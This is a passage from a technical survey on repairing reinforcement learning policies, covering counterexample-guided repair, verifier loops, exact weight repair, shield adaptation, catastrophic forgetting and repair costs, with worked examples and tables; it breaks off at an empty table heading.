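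### Searching for failures

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures, so Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, search for them systematically. They describe the conditions of a run by a few numbers, such as the mass of a cart and the length of the pole it balances. Each run gets a score that is negative if the policy breaks the safety rule. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the scores of untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. If $f^*$ is the lowest score so far and $f(p)$ the unknown score under conditions $p$, the program next tries the conditions with the largest expected improvement:

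$$EI(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; f^* - f(p))\big]$$

This favours conditions whose predicted score is bad or very uncertain. The program also excludes the area around each failure it finds, so that it searches for different ones.

The researchers repair the policy by training a second policy that starts just before each failure and learns to avoid it. They then adjust the original policy in small steps towards the second one's actions along the failed runs. Before the repair, a search limited to 200 runs found an average of 174 failures in a cart-pole policy, 80 in a pendulum policy, and about 41 each in policies for a walking robot and a lunar lander. According to the paper's text, the same search found none after the repair. But its results table lists 89 failures for the repaired pendulum policy, more than before the repair, so either the table is wrong or that repair failed.

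A directed search should find more failures than random testing if the score varies smoothly with the conditions. But a failure confined to a narrow range of conditions might not affect the scores around it, so the search could miss it. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee.

### A verifier in the loop

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, start from a loop that many provable repairs share:

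1. Search for counterexamples, which here are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state.
2. Change the policy so that it stays safe from every counterexample found so far.
3. Search again and add any new counterexamples to the collection.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the policy is safe from every state in the collection.

Whether a repair is guaranteed to hold depends on how the loop searches for failures. A verifier always finishes and finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if the loop ends, the policy is safe from every permitted starting state. A falsifier, such as the Bayesian search above, reports only genuine failures but may miss some, so if the loop ends, the policy has only passed a test and may still fail from some of those states.

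Even with a verifier, the loop may never end. Take a robot that must not cross a line on the floor, with invented figures. It approaches at up to 2 metres per second, needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$, and brakes when it is $k$ metres from the line. With $k = 0.5$, it stops in time only from speeds up to 1 metre per second. If the verifier reports the worst case, 2 metres per second, the repair raises $k$ to 2 and the next search finds nothing. But a verifier may report any counterexample. Suppose it always picks the speed halfway between the fastest safe one and 2, and each repair makes the smallest sufficient change:

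| Round | Counterexample (m/s) | New braking distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The braking distance approaches but never reaches 2 metres. Adding a small margin to each repair would end this particular loop after a few rounds.

Changing the policy in step 2 is expensive in reinforcement learning. Whether a starting state is safe depends on everything the policy does afterwards, so every trial adjustment would need new simulations. Gradients computed through a long chain of decisions also tend to explode. Boetius and Leue therefore use a safety critic, a neural network that predicts how safe a run will be without simulating it. Let $c(s)$ be a number that is negative exactly when state $s$ is unsafe. The true safety value of a starting state is the worst number along the run:

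$$V(s_0) = \min_t \, c(s_t)$$

In the braking example, $c$ could be the distance left to the line. A robot that approaches at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 0.5 overshoots by 0.625 metres, so $V = -0.625$. If the critic predicted +0.2, a repair that relied on it would leave the policy unchanged. The algorithm therefore begins each round by retraining the critic until its prediction is negative for every known counterexample. Next, it optimises the policy for a high return while requiring the predicted value to be at least zero for each of these counterexamples. It then runs simulations to check whether the counterexamples are gone, and repeats both updates if any remain.

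An inaccurate critic can't invalidate the proof, because the verifier checks the finished policy independently. But an inaccurate critic can stall the repair or make the policy needlessly cautious. In one scenario, retraining the critic on the current policy's failures overwrites what it learned from the original policy's failures. The policy can then return to its original parameters, and the loop repeats forever. The suggested remedy is to keep old unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

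The paper leaves experiments to future work. As defined, the critic receives only the starting state, so the formulas don't show how a change in the policy would change the critic's prediction. A working version would probably need the policy's action as a further input. The paper also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that runs have a fixed length. A floor on which the wheels sometimes slip would violate the first assumption.

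If the loop doesn't end, a shield could take over in the states that the verifier has not cleared. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines verification and shielding, which it describes as the two main ways to obtain formal guarantees for neural-network policies.

### Solving for the weights

Exact weight repair treats a rule as a hard constraint and solves for network weights that satisfy it, whereas ordinary training only pushes the weights towards satisfying it. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a powered lower-leg prosthesis. A network reads the angles and speeds of the upper and lower leg, along with its own recent outputs, and sets the ankle angle. The network learned by imitating recorded walking rather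 than by reinforcement learning, but the repair needs only the network and a set of inputs with their desired outputs.

The method changes one layer of the network. With $y_n$ for the output on sample $n$, $t_n$ for the desired output, $\theta_l$ for the weights of the chosen layer and $\Psi$ for the rule, it solves

$$\min_{\theta_l,\,\delta} \; \sum_n \|y_n - t_n\|^2 + \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Psi(y_n, x_n) \text{ for every repair sample}, \quad \|\theta_l - \theta_l^{\text{old}}\|_\infty \le \delta$$

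The sum keeps the outputs close to the desired ones, and $\delta$, the largest change in any single weight, keeps the layer's weights close to their old values. The rule has to hold exactly.

Changing only one layer keeps the problem manageable. The earlier layers stay the same, so the chosen layer's inputs are known for each sample, and its unknown weights multiply known numbers. If two layers changed at once, the unknown weights in the later layer would multiply other unknowns. Each node passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and the program represents this switch with a variable that is either 0 or 1 for each sample. Solving for the weights and switches together is a mixed-integer quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

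A toy network shows the limits of the guarantee. It computes $y = 2\max(0, wx)$ with $w = 1$, and the rule is $y \le 5$. The repair samples are $x = 1$, with a desired output of 2, and $x = 3$, with a desired output of 6. The output of 6 breaks the rule, so the solver reduces $w$ to 5/6, which lowers that output to exactly 5. An unseen input of 3.5 gives 5.83 and still breaks the rule. The output for $x = 1$ also drops from 2 to 1.67, although it already satisfied the rule.

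Majd and colleagues prove that any solution satisfies the rule on all the repair samples. This guarantee is modest, since anyone can check it by running the network on 150 samples. Fine-tuning and retraining also satisfied the rule on the samples that had broken it, because the researchers kept training until those samples passed. The methods differ on unseen inputs, where the evidence comes from measurements on 2,000 held-out samples. The table gives the average share of rule-breaking samples that each method corrected.

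| Rule | Exact repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ankle angle stays within a limit | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| The ankle angle changes only slowly | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| Some ankle angles are forbidden at certain thigh angles | 93% | 72% | 76% |

Exact repair has a clear advantage only on the conditional rule in the last row. The paper describes the other methods' efficacy on this rule as almost 30% lower, but the gap in its figures is 21 percentage points for fine-tuning and 17 for retraining. Exact repair took eight minutes on this rule, compared with three minutes for retraining and 18 seconds for fine-tuning, and left 7% of the violations unrepaired.

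To extend the guarantee beyond the samples, the researchers put a verifier in the loop. They tested this on the simple limit on the ankle angle. After two rounds, 88% of the samples were safe under every change of up to 1 in each input, and after three rounds all of them were. This proves safety beyond the samples themselves, but only in small neighbourhoods around them. As printed, the algorithm gives each new repair only the latest counterexamples, whereas Boetius and Leue keep the old ones. Old violations could therefore come back. The verifier would catch them, but fixing them would take extra rounds.

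The two papers use "sound" in different senses. For Boetius and Leue, a sound search reports only genuine counterexamples but may miss some. Majd and colleagues' proof requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never misses a violation.

Exact repair becomes slow as networks grow. The solver must set an on/off variable for each node and each sample, which means 4,800 variables for 150 samples and one layer of 32 nodes, and 256,000 for 1,000 samples and one layer of 256 nodes. On a network with 256 nodes per layer, the researchers stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution it had found. That solution corrected every violation, but the solver had not shown that it was the best possible. In a network with 64 nodes per layer, repairing ten well-chosen nodes took 30 minutes instead of six hours and worked almost as well, but the researchers chose those nodes by first solving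 a version of the full problem.

These rules concern only what the network outputs for a given input, so the proof requires no model of the environment, but it also can't guarantee that the wearer won't stumble. The researchers also tested the repaired policies on the physical prosthesis. One healthy person walked on it for ten minutes, using an adapter that produced strides unlike those in the training data.

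### Reducing the probability of failure

Where chance plays a part, a repair may not be able to rule out failure completely. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, instead lower the probability of reaching an unsafe state until it is at most a chosen bound $\lambda$. They combine a learned policy with a model of its environment into a Markov chain, which lists the probability $P(s,s')$ of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$. A program called a model checker then computes the risk $p_s$ of ever reaching the unsafe state from $s$:

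$$p_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, p_{s'}$$

The risk is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 in any state from which the unsafe state cannot be reached. If the risk at the start exceeds $\lambda$, the algorithm picks a state on a likely route to the unsafe state and shifts some probability towards its lower-risk successors. It then recomputes the risks and repeats. The researchers prove that each step lowers the risk from at least one state and raises it from none.

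In their example, an object moves at random between two places, and a robot catches it when both are in the same place. A catch at place 2 is dangerous. At first the robot stays or moves with equal probability. If the object starts at place 1 and the robot at place 2, the risk of a dangerous catch is 1/2. The repair raises the probability that the robot stays at place 1 from 0.5 to 0.7. This lowers the risk to 4/9, which would still exceed a bound of 0.4. If the robot also left place 2 with a probability of 0.7, the same equations would give a risk of 0.3.

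Any transition that has zero probability before the repair still has zero probability afterwards. If the kitchen robot never chops an onion, for example, the algorithm can't make it start. The algorithm also doesn't take the task reward into account, although it can favour small changes to the policy.

The result holds for the Markov chain, so its value for a real robot depends on how the researchers built the chain. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), a humanoid robot learned in a simulator to reach for objects near obstacles, and the researchers then used model checking to analyse its policy for collisions. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) describes earlier test cases for this approach as "relatively simple and confined". In *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (2017),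 the method was more effective than comparable repairs, but the comparison used an artificially generated problem.

### When the rule stops fitting

A proof loses its force when the environment departs from the model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, whose monitor for broken assumptions an earlier section described, shows how a shield can recover. The main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The original specification contains two rules and an assumption:

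- If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- High water and methane never occur together.

When they do occur together, the system pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened, here by deleting the third line. A second program checks whether any controller could still obey both rules. None could, because one rule requires the pump to run and the other requires it to be off. The learning program therefore weakens a rule, and the second program builds a new shield. With $G$ for "always" and $X$ for "at the next step", the first rule changes as follows:

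$$\text{before: } G(\text{highwater} \to X\,\text{pump})$$

$$\text{after: } G(\text{highwater} \land \neg\text{methane} \to X\,\text{pump})$$

Somebody has to decide which rule takes priority, although the researchers describe this adaptation as autonomous. Weakening the methane rule would resolve the contradiction equally well, and they chose to weaken the water rule because they assumed that pumping in methane is highly dangerous.

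The second test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, and the researchers doubled the rate once the level reached 48. In both tests, the agents trained in an environment where the shield's assumption held and then ran in one where it did not. Rewards in the mine are negative because they consist mostly of penalties.

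| Shield | Mine: episodes within the rules | Mine: average reward | Seaquest: episodes within the rule | Seaquest: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −672 | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |

The adaptive shield reduced reward only slightly in the mine and was the only one of the three to follow the rules. However, the mine score measures compliance with the repaired rules, since no agent could have followed the original ones. The new guarantee is also weaker, because it allows the water to stay high for as long as there is methane.

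In Seaquest, the researchers set the change at 48 units of oxygen so that the repair would not have to weaken any rule. The submarine rises four units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps and uses 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. If the change had come at 40 units with the submarine at full depth, no shield could have saved it, and the repair would have had to weaken the rule against running out of oxygen.

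The adaptive shield kept the rule, but the agent's average score fell from 225 points in training to 59 after the change, and the researchers suggest that the agent may need retraining. A similar repair for the onion failure would delete the assumption that slices are always available. If the specification included chopping, the repair could keep the rule that the sandwich must get made, but the policy would still have to learn when to chop.

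No monitor can detect the failure of every assumption. In a stricter version of the mine example, the shield relies on the assumption that methane always clears eventually. No finite stretch of methane can disprove this, so the monitor can only warn an engineer that the methane has lasted suspiciously long.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to prepare for a wrong model by proving safety for a set of possible models and transferring the proofs to the learned policy. While the policy runs, the method also tries to rule out models that don't fit the observations, which removes restrictions that only those models required. The set must include the right model, but nobody has to know beforehand which one it is.

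## How much prior competence does a repair destroy?

A repaired policy can satisfy its new rule everywhere and still lose unrelated skills. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities through later training catastrophic forgetting. The loss can be zero, as with a shield that never has to act, or nearly total. A repair can also replace one failure with another, as the first repair of the Mario agent on level 4 did.

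### Why a local correction spreads

An update to a Q-table changes a single entry, so a robot that retrains in a kitchen without onion slices leaves its entries for kitchens with slices unchanged, provided the state records whether there are slices. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that makes chopping more likely in one state also shifts the probabilities in others. Training corrects these side effects only if its data include the affected states, because mistakes in states outside the data don't affect the loss.

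Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right from its home to an apple, then carries the apple back to the left. Its input $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way home. The policy has only two parameters, a weight $w$ and a bias $b$:

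$$P(\text{right} \mid o) = \sigma(w\,o + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The agent already knows the way home and has to learn the way out. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and the training data cover only the new part, the way out, as in many repairs. Every update then changes $w$ and $b$ in the ratio $-c$ to 1, so each time $wo + b$ rises by 1 on the way out, it also rises by $(1-c^2)/(1+c^2) = 0.6$ on the way home, where it should stay low.

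| Policy | $w$ | $b$ | Goes right on the way out | Goes left on the way home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.6 | −3.2 | 8% | 98% |
| After training on the way out only | −4.16 | 1.92 | 98% | 54% |
| A policy that can do both | −8 | 0 | 98% | 98% |

At 54%, the agent gets 0.08 tiles closer to home per step on average, so a walk of 30 tiles would take about 375 steps, but episodes end after 100. The last row of the table shows that two parameters are enough for both directions, so the network has enough capacity to avoid forgetting. It forgets because nothing in the training data favors the solution in the last row over the one in the middle row.

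The value of $c$ measures how clearly the input separates the two situations. When $c = 1$, a change made in one situation has no effect on the other, but when $c = 0.1$, about 98% of each change carries over. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise found more forgetting when $c$ was smaller. For the kitchen robot, $c$ corresponds to how clearly its input shows whether slices are available.

In a large network, nobody can determine the damage from the parameters this way. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have not yet quantified how forgetting depends on task similarity in reinforcement learning. Some work that Wołczyk and colleagues cite found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, so a developer can't assume that a new kitchen is safe to train in because it resembles the old one.

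### A bound on the loss

Suppose the repaired policy picks a different action from the old one with probability $e$ per step, averaged over the states that the old policy visits in its old environment. If a run has $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss on the old task is at most

$$J_{\text{old}} - J_{\text{repaired}} \;\le\; \min(H,\; eH^2)$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits a bound of this form to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who studied policies that imitate a deterministic expert. Here the old policy is the expert. The two policies behave identically until they first disagree, after which, in the worst case, the repaired policy receives no further reward. The probability of any disagreement in a run is at most $eH$, and a disagreement reduces the total reward by at most $H$.

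With $H = 20$ and $e = 0.001$, at most one run in 50 contains a disagreement, and the expected loss is at most $0.001 \times 20^2 = 0.4$ out of a possible 20. The loss can reach 0.4 only if all the disagreements fall on the first step. If they are spread evenly, the expected loss is at most $0.001 \times (20 + 19 + \dots + 1) = 0.21$. If the robot recovers at once and loses only a single reward per disagreement, the limit is 0.02.

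Because of the square, the bound becomes uninformative on long runs. With 1,000 steps and the same $e$, the formula gives 1,000, which is the most the policy could earn, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A car that picks an action every 0.03 seconds takes 1,000 steps in half a minute.

The bound holds only if the old policy is deterministic, the old environment has not changed, and $e$ was measured on the states the old policy visits. Measuring agreement in the new kitchen does not meet the last condition. The bound also treats every disagreement as harmful, although some will be harmless or improvements.

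*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a version for policies that choose at random. It replaces $e$ with $\epsilon$, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies on the old policy's states. With rewards of at most 1 in size, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps. At a divergence of 0.001, the formula allows a loss of about 36. A policy with rewards between 0 and 1 can't earn more than 20, so the formula guarantees nothing unless the divergence falls below about 0.0003. Many repair methods keep a KL divergence small, but that alone proves little about how much prior competence the policy retains.

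### When the rule never triggers

A shield can enforce the rule "if there are no slices, fetch an onion and chop it" on a policy that has stopped learning. In the old kitchen this shield never acts, so $e = 0$ and the loss is zero for runs of any length. This requires an accurate trigger. If the robot's camera misses the slices on one step in 1,000, $e$ can reach 0.001, although the robot will probably just chop an onion unnecessarily.

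Retraining under the same shield is riskier because it changes the policy itself. All the training happens in a kitchen without slices, where the shield replaces every attempt to fetch one. If the update credits the executed action, the policy learns to chop. It may then start chopping in the old kitchen too, as the agent in the apple example lost its way home. The shield won't prevent this, because chopping an onion when slices are available doesn't break the rule.

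If the update credits the chosen action instead, the robot keeps the right habit for the old kitchen but still needs the shield in the new one. In either case, its behavior on the other recipe steps can change, because it also practices those steps only in the new kitchen during training.

### Adaptation and regression in changed environments

In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) measured how often agents lose their original skill when they adapt to a changed environment. They tested agents on four standard control tasks, including the cart-pole and Mountain Car tasks described earlier. Their program, AlphaTest, changes physical properties such as the pole's length and the cart's friction, then continues the agent's training for up to half the original training time.

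An agent has adapted if its average reward in the changed environment comes within 20% of its original reward. It has regressed if its reward in the original environment is then more than 5% lower than before. AlphaTest repeats the training three times for each setting with different random seeds and uses the majority result. Because testing each setting requires new training, the program searches for the border between settings where adaptation succeeds and those where it fails, and estimates the remaining settings from their neighbours.

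The table gives the share of successfully adapted settings that had no regression when two properties changed. DQN is a neural-network form of Q-learning. DQN and SAC learn partly from stored experience, while PPO learns only from recent runs of its own policy.

| Task | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 95% | 86% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| MountainCar | 55% | 82% | 80% |
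| Acrobot | 100% | 93% | 100% |

On MountainCar, PPO adapted to about 1% of the range of settings, compared with 0.2% for SAC and 0.4% for DQN. However, it regressed on 45% of the settings it adapted to. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that stored experience protects SAC and DQN. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO regressed the least of the three on CartPole.

For each task, the researchers then doubled the additional training time for the algorithm that had adapted to the fewest settings. On average, the range of settings it adapted to grew by 35%, while the share without a regression fell by 10%. On MountainCar, that share fell by 20%.

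These figures may understate the damage, because a setting counts as free of regression even if one of the three retrained agents regressed, and training stops as soon as an agent adapts. The study changes the physics of a task rather than adding a constraint, so it is only indirect evidence about constrained retraining.

### Losing a skill before it is needed

Wołczyk and colleagues studied agents that forget a skill before they reach the part of the task that needs it. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object round a wall, in that order. It had already learned the last two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning on the whole sequence destroyed those two skills while the arm was still learning the first two, and the arm did no better than one trained from scratch. When the arm was also trained to reproduce the old policy's actions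 on stored states, it completed all four stages 80% of the time.

The success rate fell faster than the change in the policy might suggest. After 100,000 training steps it was zero, even though the fine-tuned policy still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions for pushing the object round the wall. The bound allows for this, since one wrong action can ruin the rest of the attempt.

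Agents also lost earlier skills in two video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had trained from Room 7 onwards then had to learn the earlier rooms. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably, began to recover only when the agent reached that room again after about 20 million steps, and never returned to its old level. In *NetHack*, a dungeon game, ordinary fine-tuning lowered a policy's score from about 5,000 points, while fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the old policy raised it to over 10,000.

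These agents at least had a chance to relearn what they had lost, because the old situations came up again later in training, which wouldn't happen for a robot that retrains only in the new kitchen. Using larger networks didn't prevent the forgetting, although Wołczyk and colleagues didn't test any with more than a billion parameters.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation of correct examples, starting from the same models. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot model with seven billion parameters to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement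 learning left the earlier abilities almost unchanged, while imitation damaged them substantially.

Their explanation is that a new task usually has many solutions and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the old policy. They tested this on a small network that labels handwritten digits, where any label of the same parity as the digit counts as correct. Suppose the digit is even and the old network gives 40% probability to "2", 10% to "4" and 50% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning removes the odd answers and keeps the ratio between the even ones, so "2" rises to 80% and "4" to 20%. Training on examples that are always labelled "4" moves all the probability to "4". The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after training on the labelled examples.

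This divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment, depending on the measure. When the researchers trained the digit network to imitate the correct labels closest to its old answers, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The choice of examples matters more than the training method, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' success with minimal deviation on the icy roundabout.

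This divergence is useful because a developer can measure it without any old data. But its link to lost competence is only a correlation, and the bound requires measurements on old states. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof covers an idealised learner with rewards of 0 or 1. It concerns the divergence of the new policy from the old, whereas the best predictor in their experiments was the divergence of the old policy from the new. They didn't study online methods that learn from stored experience, such as DQN.

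Later work agrees more about the advantage of reinforcement learning than about its cause:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and with imitation of examples that a reinforcement learner had produced. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always bring more forgetting.
- *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large robot policies on one task after another. They forgot little with reinforcement learning, and switching to imitation brought the forgetting back.
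- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a language model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.
- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two models whose behaviour had moved almost exactly the same distance from the original. One retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small and measured distance differently from Shenfeld and colleagues.

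Reinforcement learning does not always cause so little forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues' agents learned with versions of PPO, from fresh runs of their own policy, and forgot badly in both video games. One plausible reason Shenfeld and colleagues saw less forgetting is that they started from large, broadly trained models that could already solve some of the new problems. A small kitchen policy that never chops onions is more like the game agents than like those models.

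### Defences against forgetting

| Defence | What it needs | How it can block the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replay old experience | Recordings from the old environment, or old states and the old policy | The old actions contradict the correction if the input doesn't separate the two situations |
| Penalise distance from the old policy | The old policy | The penalty also applies in the failing state, where the old action is wrong |
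| Protect important weights | The old weights and an importance score for each | The correction may need the same weights |
| Train a small add-on | The old policy, with its weights frozen | The add-on may be too small to produce the new behaviour |
| Route new cases to a new policy | A detector for new cases, and both policies in deployment | The old policy still handles any case that the detector misses |

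Replay is the most direct defence, because it trains the policy on the states the bound is about. Wołczyk and colleagues' version stores states from the earlier training and the old policy's action probabilities in them, then penalises the new policy for departing from those probabilities. This worked best on the robot arm and in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the apple example, replay would steer training towards the policy that can do both. If $c$ were 0, the two directions would look identical and no such policy would exist, so replay and repair would conflict indefinitely.

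A program without old data can apply the penalty to the states it visits during retraining, a method called kickstarting. Kickstarting worked best in *NetHack*, where the old policy was roughly right throughout. It failed completely on the robot arm and in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it penalized the agent for departing from the old policy's useless actions in unfamiliar states.

A KL penalty can discourage a repair when the old policy strongly favors the wrong action, as a failed robot's policy often does. Suppose that in a kitchen without onion slices, the old policy tries to fetch a slice with probability 0.99 and chops an onion with probability 0.01, and that only chopping earns the reward of 1. Reversing the two probabilities raises the expected reward by 0.98 but adds a KL divergence of $0.99\ln 99 - 0.01\ln 99 \approx 4.5$. The reversal therefore improves the penalized objective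 only if the penalty's weight is below about 0.22. A developer could switch the penalty off in the failing states, but would first have to identify them.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, protects individual weights. It adds the penalty

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old policy's action probabilities depend on weight $i$. On the way home in the apple example, the input is 0.5, so $F$ is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ times as large for $w$ as for $b$. The cheapest way to reach 98% on the way out is then to change $w$ by −6.4 and $b$ by 3.2, which gives exactly the policy that can do both.

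Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is less suited to large networks because it scores each weight's importance separately and ignores how weights act together. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in all three of Wołczyk and colleagues' environments, but other methods for preventing forgetting consistently beat EWC. EWC takes less computation than these alternatives and needs old data only before the repair, to compute the importance scores.

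An add-on is a small set of new weights whose output modifies that of the frozen policy. Removing it restores the old policy exactly, but while it is active it can change the policy's actions in any state. Its small size doesn't prevent this, since Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes found forgetting after small weight changes. Guan and Li's gated correction for cars solves this problem by switching the add-on off outside the states it is meant for.

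Routing likewise keeps the old policy for the old cases, so the damage depends on the detector. Guan and Li's gate, for example, still made a few previously safe scenarios unsafe. In the bound, $e$ is at most the fraction of the old policy's steps on which the detector wrongly switches to the new policy, at least if control returns to the old policy whenever the detector signals that it should.

All these defences preserve the old policy's faults along with its skills. In *NetHack*, the agent lost the ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle that brings no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment later. A defence should preserve that skill but not worthless habits, and Wołczyk and colleagues leave how to distinguish the two to future work.

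### How to test what survived

Comparing the old and new policies pair by pair requires a fixed set of scenarios from the old environment. For the kitchen robot, the set should include ordinary recipes and cases where the new rule nearly applies but must not, such as a kitchen with a single slice left. A search program can find dangerous cases, as it did for the Mario tests. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* presents a framework for this.

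The test set has to be large to catch rare damage. If a repair makes the policy fail in 1% of the situations it used to handle, the policy still has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of passing 100 tests drawn at random from those situations. With 300 tests, the chance drops to about 5%.

Since an average can hide regressions, the developer should report results for each scenario or ability. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), imitation training on only counterexamples to mathematical claims raised a model's score on a general mathematics test from 0.13 to 0.55, but lowered its score for recognising true theorems from 0.27 to 0. Reinforcement learning with a different reward for abstaining then raised the theorem-recognition score to 0.66, even though the training data contained no true theorems. The paper argues that the loss wasn't ordinary forgetting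 because it was selective and reversible, but a user who needed the model to recognise true theorems would still have noticed it.

Chance affects both the tests and the training. Suppose the old policy succeeds in all ten runs of a scenario and the repaired one fails three. If both were equally reliable, three failures among the 20 runs would all come from the repaired policy about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a regression. With five failures, the probability drops to 1.6%. Across hundreds of scenarios, some gaps this large can still arise by chance, so a tester should rerun the suspicious ones with new random seeds.

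Retraining with a different seed also produces a different policy, so a developer has to repeat the whole repair with several seeds to judge a repair method. When Biagiola and Tonella went from three training runs per setting to five, the standard error of their adaptation measure fell by 48% on average and the search took 71% longer. Before approving a particular robot, the developer also has to test the policy that will run on it, because good results from other seeds don't guarantee that this policy kept its skills.

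Small differences in the retraining environment can matter as much as the seed. On CartPole, Biagiola and Tonella found a small range of pole lengths and friction values where DQN adapted but lost its original skill, while it kept that skill at the surrounding settings. A developer who repairs the same policy for two slightly different environments therefore needs to test both repaired policies.

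It also helps to check whether further training does damage by itself. Before changing anything, Biagiola and Tonella continued training each agent ten times in its original environment and confirmed that it kept its performance. PPO needed a tighter limit on how far each update could move the policy, because with the usual limits it lost performance that it could not regain.

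## What does each option cost, and when is it better to start again?

Testing for regressions is only one of the costs of a repair, and a fix that looks cheap can turn out to be expensive once a developer adds up the rest. The total cost of one repair is

$$C = C_{\text{feedback}} + C_{\text{episodes}} + C_{\text{compute}} + C_{\text{harm}} + C_{\text{tests}} + C_{\text{regressions}}$$

The terms stand for the time people spend explaining, labelling or demonstrating; the training episodes; the computation; the failures while the policy is learning; the tests of the finished repair; and the damage from regressions that the tests miss. Developers can find most of these costs on a bill, but they have to estimate the harm from failures during learning and from missed regressions.

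The number of episodes a repair needs varies enormously. Van Waveren and colleagues' shielded robot relearned the coffee task in 24 episodes, while two rounds of Tappler and colleagues' Mario repair took about 15,000. Episodes also differ in time and risk, because a physical robot needs minutes for each one and can break something.

### A worked comparison

The invented figures below are for a company whose kitchen robots have just failed because there were no onion slices. All amounts are in dollars.

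| Cost | Shield alone | Fine-tuning | Constrained retraining | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 150 | 250 | 150 | 500 |
| Training episodes | 0 | 0 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Computation | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,500 |
| Failures while learning | 0 | 0 | 20 | 500 |
| Tests | 100 | 150 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Regressions | 50 | 160 | 80 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 600 | 500 | 6,000 |

Fine-tuning needs recordings of the right action, which take longer to make than a rule. Starting again takes more resources in every row, partly because the new policy may lack some of the old one's skills, so testers have to check them all.

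For a single failure, the shield is the obvious choice. But the robots will probably fail in other ways later. Suppose each further repair costs as much as the first, plus a charge for checking it against every earlier repair and resolving conflicts. If one repair costs $a$ and the charge for each pair is $b$, then $n$ repairs cost

$$C(n) = a\,n + b\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Suppose $b$ is $100 for shields alone, $60 for fine-tuning and $40 for constrained retraining. Shields alone have the highest $b$ because the underlying policy never changes and keeps triggering every rule.

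A company that starts again can train the new policy in many kitchens. If this policy handles four out of five later failures without a repair, and the company fixes the others for $500 each, then each later failure costs $100 on average, ignoring conflicts among these few repairs.

| Failures | Shields alone | Fine-tuning | Constrained retraining | From scratch | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
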